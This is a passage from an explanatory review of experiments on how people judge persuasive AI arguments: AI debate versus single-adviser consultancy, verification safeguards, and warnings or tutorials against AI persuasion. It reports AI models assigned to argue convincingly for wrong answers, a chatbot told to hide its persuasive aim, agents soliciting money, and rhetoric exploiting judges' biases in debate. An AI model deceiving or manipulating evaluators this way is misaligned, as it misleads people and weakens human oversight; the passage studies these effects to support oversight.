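### Safeguards that ask less of the evaluator

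An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an argument can still use the AI's error rate. If she knows that half of its arguments on this kind of question are wrong, she can report 53% confidence instead of 82%, and a client who acts only on claims above 75% will rightly hold back. People may learn to make some of this adjustment from experience. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall significantly.

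The error rate has to come from the same kind of question and the same conditions of use. Too much distrust also worsens the evaluator's score. If she gives convincing arguments a 53% chance of being right when they come from an AI that is right 80% of the time, her expected Brier score on them is 0.46 instead of the 0.30 she could have achieved.

She can also write down her own verdict before she reads the argument, because otherwise she could easily forget that she had evidence of her own. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on two-choice questions when working alone, and the AI argues for the answer she rejected. If the AI is right half the time, that answer has a 30% chance of being right before she considers the argument. At the earlier rates of 90% and 80%, a convincing argument should raise this only to 33%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the chance after the same argument is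 66%, and she should switch. The calculation assumes that her errors and the AI's are unrelated, which is unlikely if the AI makes errors that people find natural.

Writing down a verdict before seeing the AI's answer is not enough by itself to stop people abandoning right answers. The dermatology physicians, Jones's students and Ma's participants all recorded an answer first, and many still gave up right ones. But recording a verdict first seems to lose little of the benefit of using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. An organisation that keeps first verdicts can also count how often evaluators change right answers to wrong ones after consulting an AI.

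Some checks do not depend on how convincing the argument is. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) argues that AI-written mathematics must be verified by something the AI cannot persuade, such as a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In other fields, an evaluator can rerun an analysis or look up a source. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies may also help. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI that had to write at a human pace and length was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. However, these limits made the AI less persuasive overall, and the experiment did not test whether listeners became better at telling true claims from false ones.

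An evaluator who doesn't have time to check every claim can choose some at random, so she doesn't have to guess which ones are weak. The most persuasive AI set-ups in the 2025 political experiments made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which roughly 7 were inaccurate. Checking 3 of the 22 at random would find at least one inaccurate claim 70% of the time. If the argument depended on a single false claim among the 22, the same check would find that claim 14% of the time.

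## Does it help evaluators when an AI supplies the opposing argument?

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing view, but people struggle to argue for points they don't believe and often raise only superficial objections, according to research described in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). An AI system will argue for either side of almost any question on request, and may also object to its own answer. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), Hills asked ChatGPT the title question, and it replied with counter-evidence that its first answer had left out. Hills did not test whether people judge better after reading such replies.

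Tests on human judges mostly use two set-ups. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge only has to recognise a flaw when the other debater points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

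### What a second argument has to add

Simply hearing the other side may not help. Suppose a judge finds a share c of correct arguments convincing and a share w of wrong ones. In a consultancy where the adviser is wrong half the time, she accepts the answer if the argument convinces her and otherwise picks the alternative. In a debate, she picks the side that convinces her, and tosses a coin if both do or neither does. If she judges each argument separately, her accuracy is the same in both set-ups:

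accuracy = 1/2 + (c − w)/2

If c is 90% and w is 80%, as assumed earlier for an evaluator facing persuasive errors, she would be right 55% of the time either way. A debate improves on this only if the debaters' replies to each other widen the gap between c and w. If rebuttals cut the share of wrong arguments that convince her to 40%, and the share of correct ones only to 80%, her accuracy rises to 70%. If rebuttals make sound and unsound arguments look equally doubtful, she becomes less confident without becoming more accurate.

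### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The best-known result in favour of debate comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that could read and quote the stories, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with the same total word limit. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with a consultant and 88% with two debaters. They were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies.

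When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several drafts, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, although the judges here were AI models. This may explain why an earlier experiment with the same kind of question, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found no benefit from debate between AI systems. Its judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person acted as consultant (p = 0.04), compared with 78% and 80% when the advisers were AI models. The AI models of the time argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges could often reject those answers without an opponent's help.

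The judges got 88% of the questions right, and people who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, so the debaters had mostly made up for the judges' lack of access to the text. The judges also knew which quotations they could trust, because a program marked the genuine ones. A referee can usually read the paper but may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it, and no program can mark an objection as sound in the same way. Khan and colleagues had also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well, so a less carefully chosen group might do worse.

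### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on questions people already had opinions about. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could cite scientific sources. The judges gave a first answer, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

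Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views gained most from having two advisers: their final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. For sceptical judges, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The consultancy results depend heavily on whether the adviser was arguing for the right answer.

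| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

A consultant arguing alone for a wrong answer talked judges out of a right one about half the time. Adding an opponent helped mainly by making this less common. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

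Debate also improved their probability judgements, but not enough to make them good. The Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues apparently count the error once, so someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. Judges who heard both sides did only slightly better than that, and judges who heard one side did considerably worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

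### Judges who start with a false belief

The newest experiments, published in October 2026, used stronger debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, they analysed judgements from 507 people who were not chosen for expertise in these subjects. The main result comes from the 92 people who each read one debate and answered the same question before and after it. A separate group of 80 talked to a single consultant.

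| Result | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |
| People who switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| People who switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

The improvement after debates was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy made people much more confident but not more accurate.

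Accuracy started below 50% because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief. They identified these judges by first asking each person a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Having both groups let them measure whether debates corrected errors more often than they created them, but it also left unusually many errors to correct. Judges with the false belief improved from 20% to 44%, and the others from 62% to 70%, though neither change was significant by itself.

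The final 57.6% is also less impressive than the rise of 16 points. It represents 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eleven. It is also not reliably higher than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The changes of mind are better evidence of a benefit, with 19 switches to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Because the group started at 41%, its accuracy would tend to rise even if some people just guessed again, but random guesses would have produced only about three switches to the right answer for every two to the wrong one.

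The topics suited debate well. In one case, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then gave up. The debater with the false answer had to argue that there was no working supersonic airliner to ban, and the opponent could reply that Concorde had carried passengers. That fact settles the question, and a judge who has forgotten it will probably recognise it. Specialists often disagree about how much weight a fact deserves, which is harder to settle in three short turns. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

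Carro and colleagues tested whether the correction would carry over by giving 89 other people a debate and then a different question about the same subject. These people were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because it is close to the 57.6% for the question debated. But neither figure is reliably better than guessing.

A judge's confidence after a debate carries some information. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Requiring 85% confidence raised accuracy only to 75% and left just over a quarter of the judgements. An organisation could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but it should not assume that judges are right as often as their stated confidence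 implies.

Combining independent judgements was also an easy way to improve accuracy, as it was in the forecasting tournament. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65%. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't help, as 63% were right before the discussion and 62% after it.

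Debate has not always helped. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which people read only one or two turns of argument and did no better on hard reading questions. Weaker AI models that judged the 2026 debates mostly did not improve either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit judges' biases shifted verdicts towards whichever side used it, and that judges who noticed the rhetoric were no more accurate than the rest.

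### When the AI is usually right

The consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time. This is a fair test of how people cope with a deceptive adviser, but it makes a single adviser look worse than a capable AI system that is trying to answer correctly. The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When their consultant argued for the right answer, 84% of judges finished with it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 37% of judges finished with the right one. If an AI is right on a share q of questions, then

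accuracy with one adviser = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

In a debate both answers get a defender whichever one the AI would have given, so accuracy should stay at about 70%.

| AI's own answers that are right | Accept every answer | Judge one adviser | Judge a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

By coincidence, all three policies break even when the AI is right about 70% of the time. Debate is best when the AI is less accurate than that, but when it is more accurate, people would be right more often if they accepted whatever it told them. The estimate assumes that judges would treat a reliable adviser as they treated this one, but they would probably learn to trust it more. A judge who knew the AI's record could also combine that record with what she learned from the debate.

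Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be 90% accurate but catch no errors. In 100 such answers, judges who are right in 70% of debates would catch 7 of the 10 errors but wrongly reject 27 of the 90 sound answers. Using these judges is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, as it easily might in medicine or engineering.

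In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with this more reliable kind of adviser. Their 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer and then chatted with GPT-3.5, an older model, after being told that it was usually, but not always, right. For each person, the model's own answer was right on exactly three questions. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues took this idea partly from Lord, Lepper and Preston, whose participants judged research more evenly after imagining the opposite result.

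| Result | Chat only | Both arguments, then chat |
|---|---|---|
| Where someone starting at 50% would end up on the model's answer | 83% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. But the model got only 25% of the questions wrong, and the overall difference of 4 points in accuracy could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model, and people who only chatted were significantly less accurate than the model.

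The arguments may have made people warier in general without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but reading both arguments did not significantly widen that difference. Unlike in the debates, neither side could reply to the other. This might explain why there was no overall gain, although the questions, the model and the participants were also different.

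Many of the successes also depended on the model's weaknesses. The model was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still reached the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. A newer model that is consistently wrong would give participants fewer chances to find the right answer in these ways.

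Recchia and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people chatting with an AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone. When they reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

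### How accuracy and the Brier score can part

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who read both arguments had higher accuracy but a worse Brier score. This can happen because the Brier score depends on how confident people are as well as whether they are right.

Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 questions. One judge always gives its answer a 75% chance of being right. A second judge reads arguments for both answers and finds each partly convincing, so she always ends up 60% sure of her choice. She agrees with 65 of the AI's 75 right answers and rejects 12 of its 25 wrong ones, which makes her right 77 times. The lower half of the table assumes that the AI is right only half the time and that she accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones at the same rates.

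| AI right on | Judge | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | Always 75% sure of the AI's answer | 75 | 0.38 |
| 75 of 100 | Reads both arguments, 60% sure | 77 | 0.41 |
| 50 of 100 | Always 75% sure of the AI's answer | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 of 100 | Reads both arguments, 60% sure | 67 | 0.45 |

With the better AI, the second judge loses more by being unsure of her right answers than she gains by avoiding errors, but the same habits give her far better results on both measures when the AI is worse.

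Recchia and colleagues give a similar explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate, but people who only chatted were more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right. The researchers warn that the difference might not appear with a less reliable model. The reported scores must be on the scale from 0 to 2, since someone who claimed complete certainty and was right 73% of the time would score only 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 2 scale, the first judge in the example scores 0.375, almost the same as the people who read both arguments. The chat-only group scored better, at 0.329, so those people must have been surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Reading two opposing arguments seems to have reduced this difference.

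An evaluator who asks an AI for the opposing argument should not move their estimate towards 50% just because both sides sound reasonable. If the AI has a good record on this kind of question, its own answer deserves more weight than the opposing argument it was asked to make.

### Looking things up after seeing the AI's answer

Checking an argument against independent sources should be safer than weighing one AI-written argument against another. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

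The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others did little better than chance. The group was too small to show that people are better off without the AI, but its results suggest that the AI's answers added little to what careful research could find.

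Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. This happened even in the second round of recruitment, in which participants earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. When people verified a claim in the AI's reasoning, they may have counted it as support for the conclusion.

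One of their questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in only one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one version and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 explained each part of the sentence in turn. Someone who looked up the phrase for "at the funeral" would find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, and might trust its answer more. But both versions contain that phrase, so they would need to check the word that differs to tell which translation is right.

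An opposing argument can help an evaluator find the points that most need checking. Two advisers who defend different answers have reason to argue about where the answers differ, while a single adviser can spend most of its explanation on points that nobody disputes. Even an evaluator who trusts neither side could ask for the best case for each answer, note where the two cases contradict each other, and check those points first.

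She should preferably do this before she learns which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues point out that knowing or guessing an AI's answer can bias a judge before any debate begins. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using debate or a similar method had done better than people who simply consulted a modern AI that chose its own answer. The 2026 experiments don't fill this gap, because Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant its answers. None of these experiments compared an AI's objections with the ones evaluators could have thought of themselves.

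## Do warnings and short training protect people against persuasive AI?

Researchers have given people a warning or a short lesson before they talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them. These studies are the closest existing tests of whether training protects people against such an AI, but most measured only how much people's views changed, not whether those views became more accurate.

### Two theories of resistance

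The first theory is that people resist when they know someone means to persuade them. They look for a motive behind each argument and think of replies. A warning that someone will try to persuade them, which psychologists call a forewarning, puts people on guard but doesn't tell them what is wrong with any argument.

Inoculation theory, which William McGuire proposed in 1961, holds that people can resist a strong argument better if they have already seen a weaker version of it refuted. For example, a doctor might read that patients who took a certain drug lived longer, and then read the reply that only the healthier patients were well enough to take it. She should then find it easier to spot the same flaw in a more polished argument. Inoculation gives her the objection, while the consider-the-opposite prompt requires her to think of one herself, but trainers can only supply objections to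 errors they foresee.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that inoculation also protects people against arguments the training did not cover. According to inoculation theory, telling people that AI makes mistakes should protect them less than letting them experience some of those mistakes. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody had tested the idea on the distortions that AI assistants produce.

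### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran the largest test of a general warning, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political topic, talked to a language model that tried to change those views, and then gave their views again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and 15 topics. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

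People who saw no warning shifted an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the model argued for. The warning reduced this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Perhaps the extra detail added so little because people can tell which side a model is on as soon as it starts arguing.

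Orchinik and Rand got the 48% by averaging the percentage reductions for each topic and type of appeal. When they pooled the results in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of 8.42. The averages probably weight the two experiments differently, so "between a quarter and a half" is a safer summary. But some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, because the model nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. A warning can't prevent that part of the change.

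The warning did not significantly change people's trust in generative AI in general, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But people can still trust AI in general while discounting everything one chatbot tells them, including its true claims.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar reduction from disclosing a chatbot's actual purpose. In the study, 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Before the conversation, one group saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would defend, its method and an order to hide its aim.

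| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds, as the theory of forewarning predicts. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen nothing, so they had not simply disengaged. However, this kind of disclosure depends on whoever runs the chatbot being honest. An evaluator facing an AI that is deceptive, or that someone has secretly told to deceive, will get a general warning at best.

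### Labels that say only "AI"

The label alone had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. These results suggest that such notices will do little to reduce persuasion.

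Labels also fail on written messages, where the author is less obvious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for four little-known policies. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points. This shift did not differ significantly between participants told that an expert AI model had written the message, those told that a human policy expert had, and those told nothing about the author. The experiment was large enough to make it unlikely that the AI label reduced the shift by more than about 2 points compared with no label. Prior knowledge of the policy and level of education did not change the result.

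### Playing the part of a language model

Labels saying that an AI may be biased have not reliably reduced its influence either, according to research cited in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). Fan, Ge and colleagues instead tested a 15-minute tutorial that teaches people how language models work by having them play a model in training. Participants pick likely next words, imitate example answers, then choose between pairs of answers and see their score rise or fall. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages themselves. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

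Each of the 274 participants then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting "featured" hotels.

| Share persuaded | Video | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
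| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (p = 0.045), a difference of 11 percentage points. None of the three differences was significant alone. The overall result is fragile because it depends on statistical adjustments for education and experience with AI and persuasion. Comparing people within each scenario without those adjustments gives a gap of about 9 points, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). No real money changed hands, and Fan and colleagues did not test people again later.

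The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to good and bad requests alike. It may have had the least effect on the malicious request, though the groups were too small to be sure. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance was general, but they also see signs that the tutorial helped people tell good requests from bad. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 versus $61). Neither difference is convincing, since only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent anything.

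### Less persuasion can mean worse judgement

Political attitudes and donations have no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Someone who ignored everything the AI said would appear fully resistant without having evaluated any of its arguments.

Suppose an AI disagrees with an evaluator's first verdict on 100 two-choice questions, and she switches to its answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right on 80 of them, her first verdict was right on the other 20. Switching corrects 48 of her 80 errors and reverses 12 of her 20 right verdicts, so she finishes with 56 right. If a warning halves her switching rate in both cases, she corrects only 24 errors and reverses 6 right verdicts, so she finishes with 38 right. The last column below shows the result if training halved that rate only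 when the AI was wrong.

| AI is right on | Right verdicts, no warning | All persuasion halved | Only wrong arguments halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 38 | 62 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 20 of 100 | 44 | 62 | 68 |

As with the consider-the-opposite prompt, the net effect of an AI's advice is the number of wrong verdicts it corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils. If a warning halves both numbers, it also halves the net gain or loss. A general warning therefore improves accuracy only if the AI was doing more harm than good. After seeing an AI's advice, the dermatology physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled 17, for a net gain of 93. Halving both numbers would have cut that gain to about 47.

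Calibration courses that lower confidence in every answer have the same weakness. Having people read AI arguments for both sides may have it too, since it made them defer less to an AI that was usually right.

### Experiments that measured both

A few researchers have separately measured how people respond to correct and incorrect AI statements. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with answers suggested by ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely.

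In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers from GPT-3.5. Some answers were genuine, while others contained subtle or blatant fabrications. For half of the participants, each answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims to find the persuasion strategies most common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority. They then taught some of their 749 American participants about these strategies and had them practise on three claims with feedback. The full version of the briefing also included a reminder that a claim can use a persuasive technique and still be true. Everyone then rated 20 claims about recent events, of which 7 were true and 13 were falsehoods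 written by AI.

| Material and measure | Response to true material, without → with preparation | Response to false material, without → with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle answers, share accepted | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% |
| Chatbot answers with subtle errors, rated 1 to 5 | 3.98 → 4.00 | 3.29 → 3.13 |
| Chatbot answers with blatant errors, rated 1 to 5 | 3.98 → 4.00 | 2.56 → 2.30 |
| Claims about recent events, rated 1 to 7 | No change (about 5.1) | Down 0.23 |

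In the puzzle experiment, students who read the training text were more resistant to ChatGPT's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They rejected far more correct answers than the control group did (p = 0.025), but the groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong answers they rejected. The trained students accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 in the control group. With only 36 students, these figures are very uncertain. The researchers also excluded five people for skimming the training text, which may have left unusually diligent students in that group.

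The notice tested by Nahar and colleagues did better, since it lowered the ratings of false answers without changing those of genuine ones. But people could already tell the three kinds of answer apart without it, so it may only have encouraged them to act on doubts they already had. Even with the notice, they recognised only 32% of the subtle errors, up from 25%. The study also didn't test whether the notice helps when someone is arguing for the false answers.

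Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the gap between people's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and made almost no difference on familiar ones. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators who must judge unfamiliar claims. However, the briefing points out the typical style of misinformation, such as appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy, and an AI can argue for a flawed proof or statistical analysis without using either.

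The reminder that persuasive technique is not proof of falsehood may also matter. When Guo and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of strategies without this reminder, its belief in true claims fell but its belief in false ones did not. They did not detect this problem in people. Research on inoculation against human misinformation somewhat supports adding such a reminder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which learning about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

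The wider evidence on inoculation is mixed. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. But Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games that found players became more sceptical but no better at telling true news from false.

Two experiments on AI advice suggest that scepticism alone is not enough. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer questions from a law-school admission test and count the beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and giving the model's reasoning without the answer. These measures mostly reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the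 disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the model, and only on the two law-school questions.

In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants sorted images with advice from what they believed was an AI. Those told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions, even though the advice deteriorated partway through.

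### Lasting effects and expert samples

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of the warning or lesson. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them, a particular worry for someone who reads AI arguments every day. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that, among 116 middle-school pupils, those who had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier were better at judging whether an AI's answers were correct. This is more encouraging than the Estonian result, and the workshop was much longer and more practical than a four-minute text.

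Regular contact with an AI that corrects false beliefs doesn't seem to teach people to judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims more accurately while they had a persuasive AI to help them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks.

None of these experiments tested specialists judging arguments in their own field. The physicians in Pakistan who made more mistakes after seeing erroneous ChatGPT advice had all received 20 hours of training in using AI, so training does not make experts immune. But the study had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced their mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign specialists to training, show them AI arguments for both right and wrong answers some weeks later, and count how many of each they accepted.
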